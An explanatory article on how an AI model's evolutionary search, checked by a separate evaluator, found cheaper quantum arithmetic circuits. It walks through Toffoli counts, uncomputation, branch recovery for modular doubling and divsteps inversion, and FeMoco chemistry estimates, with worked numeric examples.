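# The algebraic identities and redesigns Claude Mythos 5 used to shrink quantum circuits

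## Why arithmetic is expensive on a quantum computer

A quantum computer stores information in qubits and processes it with a quantum circuit, a sequence of elementary operations called gates. Many quantum algorithms, including those for chemistry, optimization and code-breaking, use most of their gates for ordinary arithmetic, such as additions, table look-ups, square roots and inverses modulo a prime. Until recently people designed these routines by hand, and a single design could take months, according to Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*.

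In October 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 produced a set of new quantum circuits. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) gave the model eight design tasks and used a separate program to test and score each circuit it proposed. Andi Gu led the work as a fellow at Anthropic, with the Anthropic physicist Alek Kemeny and the Harvard physicists Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin. The tasks came from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. One was to add two points on an elliptic curve, a step in quantum attacks on cryptography. Another was to decode a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code within decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), a quantum optimization algorithm. A third was to compute a rotation angle for HHL, a quantum method for solving systems of linear equations.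 In seven of the eight tasks, the new circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive operations of quantum arithmetic, than the best earlier circuits. In the eighth, the model found a new way to compute inverses modulo a prime, using a classical method called divsteps that had been impractical on quantum computers.

### Qubits and Toffoli gates

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of both in which each value has a weight called its amplitude. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) explains that engineers can build qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light. A register of n qubits can be in a superposition of all 2ⁿ strings of n bits, each with its own amplitude. Reading the register gives only one string, at random, with odds that depend on the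 amplitudes. A speed-up therefore appears only when the steps make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Naru News' *What is a quantum computer* calls the popular idea that a quantum computer "tries every answer at once" only half right.

Arithmetic enters as a step inside such algorithms. Given a superposition of inputs x, the circuit must write f(x) beside each x:

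Σ αₓ |x⟩|0⟩ → Σ αₓ |x⟩|f(x)⟩

Here αₓ is the amplitude of x, and the brackets |·⟩ enclose the contents of a register. The arithmetic must leave the amplitudes unchanged, because the rest of the algorithm depends on them.

The main building block of f is the Toffoli gate. It acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c XOR (a AND b))

A Toffoli gate flips bit c if bits a and b are both 1, so if c starts at 0, the gate writes a AND b into it. Toffoli and NOT gates can together compute any function of bits. Adding two n-bit numbers takes about n Toffoli gates.

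Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a useful quantum computer needs error correction, which spreads each logical qubit (a unit of protected memory) over many physical ones. The surface code, a widely studied error-correction scheme, uses roughly 2d² physical qubits per logical qubit, where d measures the strength of the protection. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) takes d = 50 for a large chemistry calculation, or about 5,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. Qubit counts below are of logical qubits unless the text says otherwise.

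Some gates, such as NOT and controlled-NOT (which flips one qubit if another is 1), are easy to carry out on data in this protected form. The Toffoli gate is harder, as is the T gate, a smaller operation from which circuits can assemble Toffolis. *Even more efficient quantum computations of chemistry through tensor hypercontraction* (Lee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) explains that these gates take far longer than any others and tie up a very large number of physical qubits. With physical error rates of one in a thousand, it puts one T gate at about 15 qubit-seconds, equivalent to keeping 15,000 physical qubits busy for a millisecond. Designers therefore count Toffoli gates to estimate how demanding a circuit is to run, count logical qubits to measure memory, and usually ignore everything else.

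### No branching and no erasing

Gu and colleagues name two constraints that ordinary programs do not face.

An ordinary program can check a value and decide what to do next. A quantum circuit can't, because its input may be a superposition of strings that need different steps. The circuit applies the same gate sequence to every input, so a step meant for only some inputs becomes a controlled operation, which acts only where a control qubit is 1. If one branch of a program takes 100 Toffoli gates and the other takes 1,000, an ordinary computer runs only one branch, but the circuit contains both, about 1,100 gates in all, unless the designer finds a form of the calculation that serves both. Similarly, a program can leave a loop as soon as it has the answer, but a circuit has to include enough rounds for the slowest input it must handle.

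Quantum circuits must also be reversible. Every quantum operation except measurement has an inverse, so a circuit cannot simply overwrite or discard a value. An ordinary AND is not reversible, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly by keeping the inputs a and b and putting the answer in a third qubit, but this makes intermediate results accumulate.

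Intermediate results cannot stay in the spare qubits either. Suppose a circuit should flip a target qubit t when three qubits a, b and c are all 1, and it has one spare qubit s that starts at 0.

1. A Toffoli gate on a and b writes a AND b into s.
2. A Toffoli gate on s and c flips t if both are 1. The target now has the right value.
3. The first Toffoli gate runs again. It flips s exactly when a AND b is 1, so s returns to 0.

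Step 3 is uncomputation, which an ordinary program would leave out because it contributes nothing to the answer. To see why the circuit needs it, suppose a is 1, c is 0, and b is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, made from 0 by an operation called a Hadamard gate. Applying a second Hadamard gate to b after the circuit runs should return it to 0 with certainty. But if s still holds a AND b, it holds a copy of b, because a is 1. The two halves of the superposition then differ in s as well as in b, so their amplitudes can no longer cancel, and reading b gives 0 or 1 with equal odds. The target never changes in this example, so the error comes entirely from the value left in s.

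Step 3 can be done without a Toffoli gate. Gidney's *Halving the cost of quantum addition* computes an AND with four T gates and erases it with none. In the procedure, as Khattar and colleagues describe it, the circuit measures s in a way that gives a random 0 or 1 and reveals nothing about the value of s. If the outcome is 1, every part of the superposition in which a AND b was 1 has gained a minus sign, which a two-qubit gate on a and b removes without using any T gates. Our example then takes two Toffoli gates instead of three. The method saves work only when the sign is easy to correct. If s held the result of a long calculation, correcting the sign could mean repeating much of that calculation.

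### Storing a value, recomputing it or recovering it

If the same circuit needs a AND b again much later, it can either keep s, which occupies a qubit the whole time, or clear s and recompute it using one more Toffoli gate. The choice hardly matters for a single bit, but when a routine has several hundred rounds that each leave a record behind, this choice can determine how large a machine the algorithm needs.

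An algebraic identity, which is an equation that holds for every permitted value of its variables, can sometimes remove the dilemma. If an identity expresses a stored value in terms of values the circuit already has, the stored copy is redundant and the circuit can clear it.

Doubling a number modulo an odd prime p gives a small example. Let x lie between 0 and p − 1. The result y is 2x if that is less than p, and 2x − p otherwise. Write s = 0 for the first case and s = 1 for the second, so that

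y = 2x − s·p

The circuit compares 2x with p, writes s into a spare qubit and subtracts p if s is 1. It now has y, but also s, a record of the branch. Doubling 256 times in this way would leave 256 such records. But 2x is even and p is odd, so y is odd exactly when the circuit subtracted p:

s = y mod 2

With p = 7, doubling 5 gives 10 − 7 = 3, which is odd, while doubling 2 gives 4, which is even. The last bit of y is therefore a second copy of s. One controlled-NOT gate from that bit returns s to 0, so the same spare qubit can be used for all 256 doublings. Branch recovery means working out from the current values which branch an earlier step took, instead of storing a record of it. Here the rule takes only one simple gate. For other algorithms, a rule may be hard to find, or may take so many gates that storing the record is better.

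An identity can also let a circuit store quantities that need fewer bits. In *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, Sharma and Lau (2026) used an AI-assisted search modelled on that of Gu and colleagues to design a circuit for pricing a contract that depends on three assets over twenty dates. Their reference circuit stores a running return for each asset, with 26 bits after the binary point. In their benchmark, each return is a fixed linear combination of three running sums of whole numbers between 0 and 31. After twenty dates a sum is at most 620, which fits in ten bits. A circuit that stores only the three sums, and computes the returns when a test needs them, used 7,551 Toffoli gates and 518 qubits, compared with 16,810 and 556 for the reference. Part of that saving comes from other changes. The circuit also replaces some irrational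 coefficients with close fractions, so it implements the contract approximately.

### The combined cost

Since qubits and gates trade against each other, a search needs a rule for ranking circuits that are better in one and worse in the other. The score in the October work was the combined cost:

combined cost = number of Toffoli gates × peak number of qubits

The peak is the largest number of qubits in use at any one time, including those that hold inputs and outputs. For the pricing circuits just described, the product fell from about 9.35 million to 3.91 million, a factor of 2.39. Adding ten qubits to a circuit with 1,000 Toffoli gates and 100 qubits lowers the product only if it saves at least 91 gates.

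The product of the Toffoli count and the peak qubit count leaves out a lot. Two circuits can have the same number of Toffoli gates while one finishes much sooner because it runs many of them in parallel. A circuit that needs its peak number of qubits only briefly gets the same score as one that needs them throughout. Sharma and Lau state that their counts are not estimates of circuit depth (the number of successive layers of gates) or of physical qubits. *Halving the cost of QROM again via dense encoding* (2026), on look-up tables, counts each AND as one Toffoli and its erasure as zero, and leaves the scheduling of non-Toffoli gates, measurement delays and physical layout to future work. Multiplying also treats a 10% saving in qubits as equal to a 10% saving in gates, which may be wrong for a machine that is short of only one of them. Gu and colleagues accept that the right score depends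 on the hardware and the application, according to 林 (2026), in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*.

### What redesign did for FeMoco

Chemistry has the best-documented gains from better circuits and algorithms. FeMoco, the iron-molybdenum cofactor, is a cluster of atoms in nitrogenase, the enzyme that lets bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form living things can use. Calculating its lowest energy has become a standard benchmark for quantum algorithms. *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (Low, King and colleagues, 2025) lists the successive estimates for a model with 54 electron orbitals. The last column here is the product of the paper's two counts.

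| Year | Main change | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First estimate | 111 | 5.0 × 10¹³ | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2019 | Qubitization | 3,320 | 9.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2020 | Double factorization | 3,600 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10¹³ |
| 2020 | Tensor hypercontraction | 2,142 | 5.3 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| 2024 | Use of symmetries | 1,994 | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 5.2 × 10¹² |
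| 2025 | Spectrum amplification | 1,137 | 3.41 × 10⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹¹ |

The number of Toffoli gates fell from 50 trillion to about 340 million, a factor of nearly 150,000, with no change in the assumed hardware. Lee and colleagues calculated that preparing the T gates alone for the 2017 method would occupy a million physical qubits for four decades. The product of gates and qubits fell less, by a factor of about 14,000, because the number of qubits rose tenfold. In 2019, qubitization, which replaces simulation in small time steps with repeated use of one compact circuit, cut the number of gates about 500-fold but needed thirty times as many qubits. Later methods reversed much of that increase, largely by compressing the table of forces between electrons.

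The latest large improvement, spectrum amplification, relies on algebra. It estimates the square root of a small energy and then squares the answer. If the energy is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and knowing the root to within 0.005 gives the energy to within about 0.001. Because the root can be estimated less precisely than the energy, the quantum computer can repeat its circuit fewer times.

Even one algorithm can have several valid combinations of Toffoli count and logical qubit count. *Quantum Simulation of First-Quantised Chemistry with a Sum-of-Squares Representation* (2026) compares Toffoli counts for the 54-orbital model at memory sizes between 173 and 1,031 logical qubits. Estimates of the physical machine's size vary even more. Lee and colleagues estimated four million physical qubits and just under four days for their 2020 method. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat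 qubits* (2026), which assumes a different kind of hardware, estimates 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours for the 54-orbital model.

Improving a small part of the circuit can still shorten the running time. In October 2026, *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* changed only the circuit for one kind of rotation in the method of Low and colleagues. This reduced the estimated running time for a larger model of FeMoco, with 76 orbitals, from 8.71 to 7.81 hours on the same hardware.

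## How Claude searched for designs

Claude's circuits came from a search method that Gu and colleagues call evolutionary. Over many rounds, a language model proposes designs, a separate program called the evaluator tests and scores them, and the better ones become the starting point for new proposals. Gu and colleagues managed the rounds with OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs in the same way. *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery*, a paper by another team that adapted OpenEvolve to circuits that simulate how a quantum system changes over time, divides the cycle into mutation, evaluation and selection. A mutation here is a new program that the model writes after reading an old one, so unlike biological mutations, it isn't random, and a single mutation can replace the whole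 algorithm.

### One round of the search

For each task, people wrote a plain-language specification of the inputs, the required output, the precision and the conditions under which a circuit fails. Claude started from this text and a blank program, not from a published circuit, though it could still draw on whatever it had learned about such circuits in training.

1. A fresh session of Claude receives the specification and a program to improve, which in the first round is the blank one.
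2. Claude writes a Python program that produces a circuit. While working, it can call a reference function that computes the right answer on an ordinary computer. It can also start subagents, which are further sessions of the model that take on part of the problem.
3. The evaluator runs the program, tests the resulting circuit and counts its Toffoli gates and qubits. It returns a verdict with any errors, and a score.
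4. OpenEvolve selects candidates for the next round.

Claude writes a Python program instead of a list of gates because the larger circuits contain millions of gates. A short loop can generate 256 copies of the same block. The program finishes running before the circuit receives any quantum data, so its choice of design can depend on the prime or the number of bits, but not on the input x. The same program can often build a much smaller version of the circuit. A circuit that doubles 8-bit numbers, for example, has at most 256 inputs, few enough to test them all.

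The reference function helps only partly. For doubling modulo a prime, it would be one line of code that doubles x and takes the remainder. It gives the right y for any x, but it doesn't show how to clear the spare qubit that records whether the circuit subtracted the prime.

The score is the combined cost, so lower is better. A circuit has to pass a correctness test before it is scored, because an empty circuit uses no Toffoli gates and would otherwise get the best score.

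### Testing a large circuit on an ordinary computer

Gu and colleagues point out that testing a general quantum circuit directly requires either a full-scale quantum computer or a classical simulation whose computing requirements grow exponentially. A complete description of 900 qubits, about the size of some point-addition circuits, contains 2⁹⁰⁰ amplitudes, a number with 271 digits. The evaluator avoids this by allowing only certain kinds of operation. 林 reports from the public code that the evaluator can then track one set of bits and one plus or minus sign for each test input.

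This works because NOT, controlled-NOT and Toffoli gates turn any string of bits into exactly one other string. Others, such as controlled-Z, leave the bits unchanged and reverse the sign of the amplitude when two chosen bits are both 1. A circuit made of these gates never splits one string into several, so 900 bits and a sign fully describe its state at every step. A Hadamard gate would split a string in two, and forty of them on different qubits would produce about a trillion strings. Erasing a spare qubit by measurement also works, because it leaves a single string, sometimes with a minus sign.

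Testing one string at a time also covers superpositions, because quantum circuits act on each part of a superposition separately. For every input x, the circuit should do this:

|x⟩|0⟩|0⟩ → +|x⟩|f(x)⟩|0⟩

The second register holds the output, and the third holds the scratch qubits, which store temporary values. If the line is true for every x, it is also true for any superposition of inputs, with all amplitudes unchanged. The evaluator therefore checks the output, the sign (or phase), and whether the scratch qubits have returned to zero.

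A circuit can give the right answer but still fail either of the last two checks. For example, the small circuit from earlier flips a target t when a, b and c are all 1, using a spare qubit s to hold a AND b. With a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and t = 0, the target should stay at 0. The table compares three ways of ending the circuit.

| Last step | Output t | Spare qubit s | Sign | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
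| A Toffoli gate clears s | 0 | 0 | + | Pass |
| None | 0 | 1 | + | Fail: s still holds a AND b |
| A measurement clears s with outcome 1, and no gate corrects the sign | 0 | 0 | − | Fail: wrong sign |

All three circuits leave the correct value in t, so all three would pass a test of the answer alone. A leftover value in s stops amplitudes from cancelling, and a wrong sign can be just as harmful. If a is 1, c is 0 and a Hadamard gate has put b into an equal superposition, the minus sign applies only to the half of the superposition where b is 1. A second Hadamard gate then sets b to 1 with certainty instead of returning it to 0.

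For large inputs, the evaluator can test only a sample. In the point-addition task, which uses 256-bit numbers, it draws 100,000 inputs and accepts a circuit that fails on at most 20. About 90% of such samples would miss a fault that affects one input in a million, and the circuit would almost certainly pass even if the fault appeared. A pass is therefore good evidence that a circuit is rarely wrong, but it doesn't prove that the circuit is always right.

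### Designing a circuit instead of rewriting one

Most automated optimizers avoid the testing problem by starting from a working circuit and applying a fixed list of rewrite rules. Each rule replaces a group of gates with one that does the same thing but needs fewer resources. One simple rule deletes two identical Toffoli gates in a row, because the second undoes the first. Since every rule preserves what the circuit does, the final circuit is correct on every input if the original was, and nobody has to simulate it. But as Gu and colleagues note, such an optimizer can reach only variations of the circuit it started with.

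Doubling modulo a prime p shows what a list of small gate patterns can miss. Suppose a circuit computes y = 2x mod p, keeps x, and records in a bit s whether it subtracted p. Clearing s by comparing 2x with p a second time takes roughly 256 Toffoli gates for 256-bit numbers. A single controlled-NOT gate from the last bit of y also clears s, but only because 2x is even and p is odd, which makes y odd exactly when p was subtracted. The list has no obvious way to express this fact about numbers. Rules that preserve a circuit's behaviour exactly also cannot remove the gates that handle rare inputs, even where the task permits a few failures.

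The boundary is not absolute. One optimizer that uses reinforcement learning to reduce T gates arrived at a multiplication method similar to Karatsuba's, which replaces four small multiplications with three. Still, Claude had much more freedom, since it could discard the whole algorithm and write another. That freedom made an evaluator necessary, because Claude's way of producing circuits did not guarantee that they would work.

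### What people contributed

People chose the eight tasks, wrote the specifications, and set the scoring rule and the allowed failure rate. These choices shaped the results. If the score had counted only qubits, for example, a slow but very compact circuit would have beaten the balanced designs that the combined score favours.

People did little once a search was running. *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами* (Antipov, 2026) reports that nobody intervened in the ordinary cycles of proposal and testing. The researchers did occasionally prompt Claude to think more broadly during the point-addition run, which took about 53 hours. Anthropic's description of the model as "working largely on its own" fits the search but not the framing of the problem. The 53 hours are elapsed time, and several sessions can work at once, so the figure does not measure the total computation and cannot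 be compared directly with the months that a human designer might take.

Anthropic also remarked that Claude tended towards familiar approaches. This habit can hurt an evolutionary search, because a new idea usually scores worse at first than a polished version of an old one. For example, divsteps, the method Claude eventually used for modular inversion, runs for hundreds of rounds and needs a great deal of memory until the circuit has some way to clear the records of those rounds. A search that kept only the best-scoring candidate at each stage could drop such a design long before anyone found the improvement that made it worthwhile.

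To counter this, the researchers had the search explore several approaches in parallel and keep useful candidates, so that an unfamiliar design had time to improve before it was compared with the best one so far. The prompts to think more broadly served the same purpose. They supplied no mathematics, but such prompts can determine whether a search moves beyond a familiar design. The researchers therefore put little effort into the point-addition result, but their influence on it is hard to measure.

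### From a guess to a proof

Modular inversion, finding the number whose product with a given number is 1 modulo a prime, takes most of the resources in point addition. Each round of the divsteps inversion method follows one of several branches, and Claude proposed recovering which branch was taken instead of storing a record of them all. According to Antipov, Claude's first recovery rules held only on small examples.

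Halving modulo an odd prime p, a much simpler operation, shows how a rule can mislead in this way. The result y is x/2 if x is even and (x + p)/2 if x is odd. To clear its record of the branch, the circuit has to determine from y whether x was odd. With p = 7, the even inputs 0, 2, 4 and 6 give 0, 1, 2 and 3, while the odd inputs 1, 3 and 5 give 4, 5 and 6. In three-bit binary, the leading bit of y is 1 exactly when x was odd, so one controlled-NOT gate seems to be enough. The rule also holds for p = 3 and p = 31. But it fails for p = 5, where the odd input 1 gives 3, which is 011 in binary and has a leading bit of 0.

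A line of algebra explains the failure. An even x is at most p − 1, so y is at most (p − 1)/2. An odd x is at least 1, so y is at least (p + 1)/2. The correct rule is therefore

x was odd exactly when y ≥ (p + 1)/2

The numbers 3, 7 and 31 are each one less than a power of two, so this threshold falls where the leading bit changes. In general, the circuit needs a comparison, which takes about as many Toffoli gates as an addition.

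More testing does not always expose a false rule. The elliptic curve behind Bitcoin's signatures uses the prime 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977, which is so close to a power of two that the leading-bit rule gives the wrong branch for only about two billion of the nearly 2²⁵⁶ possible values of y, fewer than one in 10⁶⁷. A random sample would almost certainly contain none of them. A circuit built on the false rule would work in practice, but anyone who trusted the tests and reused the rule for another prime could get wrong answers.

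When its early rules failed, Claude switched from guessing to algebra. It derived new relations between the quantities in the calculation and used them to find a formula for recovering past steps. It then tested the formula numerically and wrote a formal proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. 林 notes that the proof covers the mathematics of the formula but not the complete circuit or its gate and qubit counts. The evidence for the full circuit still comes from the evaluator's sampled tests, which outsiders can repeat with the public code.

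A Google DeepMind project took formal proof further. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a Lean library in which teams of language-model agents write quantum programs and prove both that the programs meet a formal specification and what resources they use. The agents share results through wikis and discuss ideas at conferences. The project uses proofs because ordinary computers can evaluate quantum algorithms only on small or restricted instances. Gu and colleagues' evaluator handles large circuits by restricting the gates, whereas a proof needs no simulation and can cover algorithms outside that restriction. Kohli reports a 290-fold improvement over an earlier baseline in quantum arithmetic, and smaller improvements in simulations relevant to fusion (11-fold), photochemistry (8-fold) and drug metabolism (2.5-fold). Parallel search improved by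 at most 1.4-fold.

Sampling can still be much easier than proof when a task allows a circuit to fail on a small fraction of inputs, which matters for several of Claude's designs. If the limit is one failure in 5,000 inputs, counting the failures in a large sample is easy. Proving that the circuit stays within that limit requires a mathematical account of how often the difficult inputs occur.

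## Recovering past steps of a modular inversion instead of storing them

The formula that Claude proved in Lean is part of a circuit for modular inversion. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1 after division by 7. The traditional way to find an inverse is Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. Dividing 7 by 3 gives 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, so −2 × 3 equals 1 modulo 7, and −2 equals 5 modulo 7.

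Euclid's algorithm is poorly suited to quantum circuits. The quotients vary in length, the number of divisions depends on the input, and each division has to compare two long numbers. A circuit has to allow for the worst case at every step. In 2019 Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published a more uniform method, built from small identical rounds called divsteps. They designed it for ordinary cryptographic software, where a running time that varies with the data can reveal a secret key.

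### The divstep

A divstep acts on three numbers (δ, f, g), where f is always odd. To invert x modulo a prime p, the calculation starts with f = p and g = x. Each round takes one of three branches.

| Branch | Condition | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | δ > 0 and g odd | (1 − δ, g, (g − f)/2) |
| Add | δ ≤ 0 and g odd | (1 + δ, f, (g + f)/2) |
| Halve | g even | (1 + δ, f, g/2) |

Because f is odd, g − f and g + f are both even when g is odd, so dividing either by 2 gives a whole number. No branch changes the greatest common divisor of f and g. Adding one number to the other or subtracting it preserves the divisor, and halving an even g cannot remove a common factor because f is odd. After enough rounds, g reaches 0 and f is the greatest common divisor, up to its sign. The documentation of libsecp256k1, a software library for the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses, gives an example with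 21 and 14. Starting from δ = 1, the rounds halve, swap and add, ending at f = 7 and g = 0.

The counter δ replaces the comparison of f with g. Each round without a swap raises δ by 1 and, roughly speaking, shortens g. A positive δ therefore suggests that g is now smaller than f, and the next time g is odd, the swap moves g into f. The choice of branch depends only on the sign of δ and the lowest bit of g, however long the numbers are.

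A circuit can also run the same number of rounds for all inputs without checking which ones have finished. Once g is 0 it is even, so every further round takes the halve branch and changes only δ.

Bernstein and Yang started δ at 1. Later work found that starting at 1/2 cuts the number of rounds by about a fifth. Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, uses this version for 256-bit numbers, with a limit of 590 rounds. Its code stores the integer ζ = −δ − 1/2 instead of δ. 林 reports that the Lean proof in Claude's code repository also gives a worst case of 590 rounds, which suggests that Claude's circuit starts δ at 1/2 too. The calculations below use 1/2, so δ is never 0.

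### Inverting 3 modulo 7

To get an inverse as well as a greatest common divisor, the calculation keeps two more numbers, d and e, which express f and g as multiples of x:

f ≡ d·x (mod p)
g ≡ e·x (mod p)

d starts at 0, because f = p is 0 modulo p, and e starts at 1. Each round applies the same operations to d and e, modulo p, as it does to f and g. For instance, halving an odd number modulo 7 requires adding 7 first, so half of 1 is (1 + 7)/2 = 4.

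| Round | Branch | δ | f | g | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1/2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Swap | 1/2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Halve | 3/2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Swap | −1/2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Halve | 1/2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Swap | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

After five rounds, g is 0 and f is −1, so the first congruence is −1 ≡ 2 × 3 (mod 7). Negating both sides gives 1 ≡ −2 × 3 (mod 7), so the inverse of 3 is −2, which is 5 modulo 7. The circuit must negate d in this way whenever f ends at −1.

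### Three possible predecessors

Ordinary software can discard its record of each branch after the round. A quantum circuit must be able to run every round backwards, and δ, f and g often do not contain enough information for that. Solving the three rules for the old values gives the states that could have come just before (δ, f, g).

| Last branch | Previous state | Possible when |
|---|---|---|
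| Swap | (1 − δ, f − 2g, f) | δ ≤ 1/2 |
| Add | (δ − 1, f, 2g − f) | δ ≤ 1/2 |
| Halve | (δ − 1, f, 2g) | Always |

A swap starts from a positive δ, so it leaves δ at 1/2 or below. An add starts from a negative δ and raises it by 1, so it also leaves δ at 1/2 or below. If δ is 3/2 or more, the last round must therefore have been a halving. Otherwise, it could have been a swap, an add or a halving. For example, the state (1/2, 3, −2) from round 1 could have come from (1/2, 7, 3) by a swap, from (−1/2, 3, −7) by an add or from (−1/2, 3, −4) by a halving.

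Knowing the prime and the number of rounds does not settle the matter. Inverting 2 modulo 7 gives these states:

(1/2, 7, 2) → (3/2, 7, 1) → (−1/2, 1, −3) → (1/2, 1, −1) → (1/2, −1, −1) → (1/2, −1, 0)

After four rounds the state is (1/2, −1, −1), as in the calculation for 3. The input 2 reached it by a swap and the input 3 by a halving. A circuit that held only δ, f and g would map these two different inputs to the same bits, which no reversible circuit can do.

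Modular doubling is easier to reverse than the divstep because a result y could have come from only two numbers, y/2 and (y + p)/2, and exactly one of them is a whole number. That test doesn't work for the divstep, because all three candidates are whole numbers and each has the parity its branch requires. Telling them apart requires information besides δ, f and g.

### What a stored history costs

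The straightforward solution is to record which branch each round takes. This needs at most two bits per round, one for whether g was odd and one for whether δ was positive, or 1,180 qubits for 590 rounds. In principle the first bit is enough, because the starting value of δ and the parities of g determine every later δ. But that still takes 590 qubits, more than the 512 that f and g occupy at 256 bits each. As f and g shrink, a circuit can reuse some of their qubits for the record, but only if it manages registers whose lengths change.

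Many designs keep a record of the inversion's steps because it is useful, even though it takes up space. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) describes circuits from ECDSA.Fail, a public challenge in which people and AI agents try to reduce the resources needed for point addition. These circuits first run the greatest-common-divisor calculation and write its decisions into a quantum transcript. They then read the transcript to update the registers that hold numbers modulo p. The design uses a longer transcript to avoid full-width comparisons and swaps that depend on the data.

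The history is redundant once the circuit has the inverse. Each nonzero x has exactly one inverse, so the inverse determines x, and x determines every branch. The circuit could compute the whole history from the inverse, but that would take another inversion. Recovering branches is therefore useful only if a small calculation on the current values can identify the latest one. The circuit can then clear its branch qubits after each round and reuse them in the next, as in modular doubling.

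### What Claude's circuit recovers

Claude's architecture partly follows this plan. According to 林, who read the architecture notes in the repository, the circuit uses values that remain in its registers to work out some of the earlier branches. Recovery also takes gates, so the circuit recovers the branches that need few gates and records those that need many. Changing the cutoff produces a family of circuits, some with fewer qubits and others with fewer gates.

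This mixture explains how divsteps could become practical even though reversing them takes extra resources. The search can use the combined measure to select which branches to record. Existing elliptic-curve circuits already make several compromises of this kind. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) compared gate-optimized, compressed and register-sharing versions and found that no single algorithm was best in both space and time.

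Neither 林 nor Antipov gives Claude's recovery relations as formulas, so the derivation below comes directly from the definition of the divstep and is not Claude's formula. It shows what a recovery relation can look like, why one can hold for every input, and why some branches take more work to recover than others.

### How the coefficients can reveal a branch

The numbers d and e are a natural place to look for the missing information, since they carry the link to x. But halving them modulo p is awkward, because clearing the record of which branch each halving took requires a full comparison. Bitcoin Core's code avoids these halvings by multiplying the coefficients by 2 in every round to keep them whole numbers, and correcting for the accumulated factor later.

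Call the scaled coefficients a and b. After n rounds they satisfy

2ⁿ·f ≡ a·x (mod p)
2ⁿ·g ≡ b·x (mod p)

They start at a = 0 and b = 1 and change as follows.

| Branch | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 2b | b − a |
| Add | 2a | b + a |
| Halve | 2a | b |

The new a is always twice something, so a is always even. The number b starts odd, and each round either leaves it alone or adds or subtracts the even number a, so b is always odd. These two facts are enough to identify a swap. After a swap, a is twice an odd number, so it is not a multiple of 4. After an add or a halving, a is twice an even number, so it is a multiple of 4. Therefore

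the last round was a swap exactly when a mod 4 = 2

The circuit can read whether a round made a swap from the second-lowest bit of a, with one controlled-NOT gate and no Toffoli gates. For example, the inputs 2 and 3 both reach (1/2, −1, −1) after four rounds. For the input 2, the round made a swap and a is 6, so the bit is 1. For the input 3, there was no swap and a is 4, so the bit is 0.

Distinguishing an add from a halving is harder. If δ is 3/2 or more, the round was a halving. The remaining rounds started with a negative δ, which happens only in the rounds following a swap. The first round after a swap starts with a equal to 2w and b equal to w minus the old a, where w is the value of b just before the swap.

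For δ to be negative after the swap, it must have been at least 3/2 before it. The round before the swap was then a halving, which left a as a multiple of 4. So after the swap b equals w modulo 4. If the next round is a halving, b does not change and still equals w modulo 4. If it is an add, b increases by 2w. Since w is odd, 2w equals 2 modulo 4, and b now differs from w by 2. In both cases a becomes 4w, so the circuit can find w by ignoring the two lowest bits of a. The rule for this round is

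the round was an add exactly when b and a/4 differ in their second-lowest bits

The table uses these rules to run the inversion of 3 backwards without any stored history. It starts from the final state.

| Round to undo | State after it | a | b | What identifies the branch | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1/2, −1, 0) | −6 | −7 | a mod 4 = 2 | Swap |
| 4 | (1/2, −1, −1) | 4 | −3 | b and a/4 agree in the second-lowest bit | Halve |
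| 3 | (−1/2, −1, −2) | 2 | −3 | a mod 4 = 2 | Swap |
| 2 | (3/2, 3, −1) | 4 | 1 | δ is at least 3/2 | Halve |
| 1 | (1/2, 3, −2) | 2 | 1 | a mod 4 = 2 | Swap |

In round 4, a/4 is 1 and b is −3. Computers write −3 as a string of ones ending in 101, so its second-lowest bit is 0. The second-lowest bit of 1 is also 0, so the bits match and the round was a halving. The third round of the inversion of 2 is an add, which leaves a at 4 and b at 3. Here a/4 is again 1, with a second-lowest bit of 0, and the second-lowest bit of 3 is 1, so the bits differ, as the rule requires for an add.

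A stretch with negative δ can last for several rounds, and the rule becomes harder to apply as the stretch goes on. Let c₁, c₂, … be 1 for each add and 0 for each halving since the last swap. After m such rounds a equals 2ᵐ⁺¹·w, and

b ≡ w·(1 + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + … + 2ᵐ·cₘ) (mod 2ᵐ⁺¹)

This holds because a long stretch of negative δ requires an equally long run of halvings before the swap, and those halvings give the old a enough factors of 2 to vanish from the congruence. The latest branch, cₘ, is the highest bit of the quotient b/w in this small modular arithmetic. For m = 1 and m = 2, the division reduces to comparing one bit of b with one bit of w. From m = 3 onwards, it needs AND operations, which require Toffoli gates.

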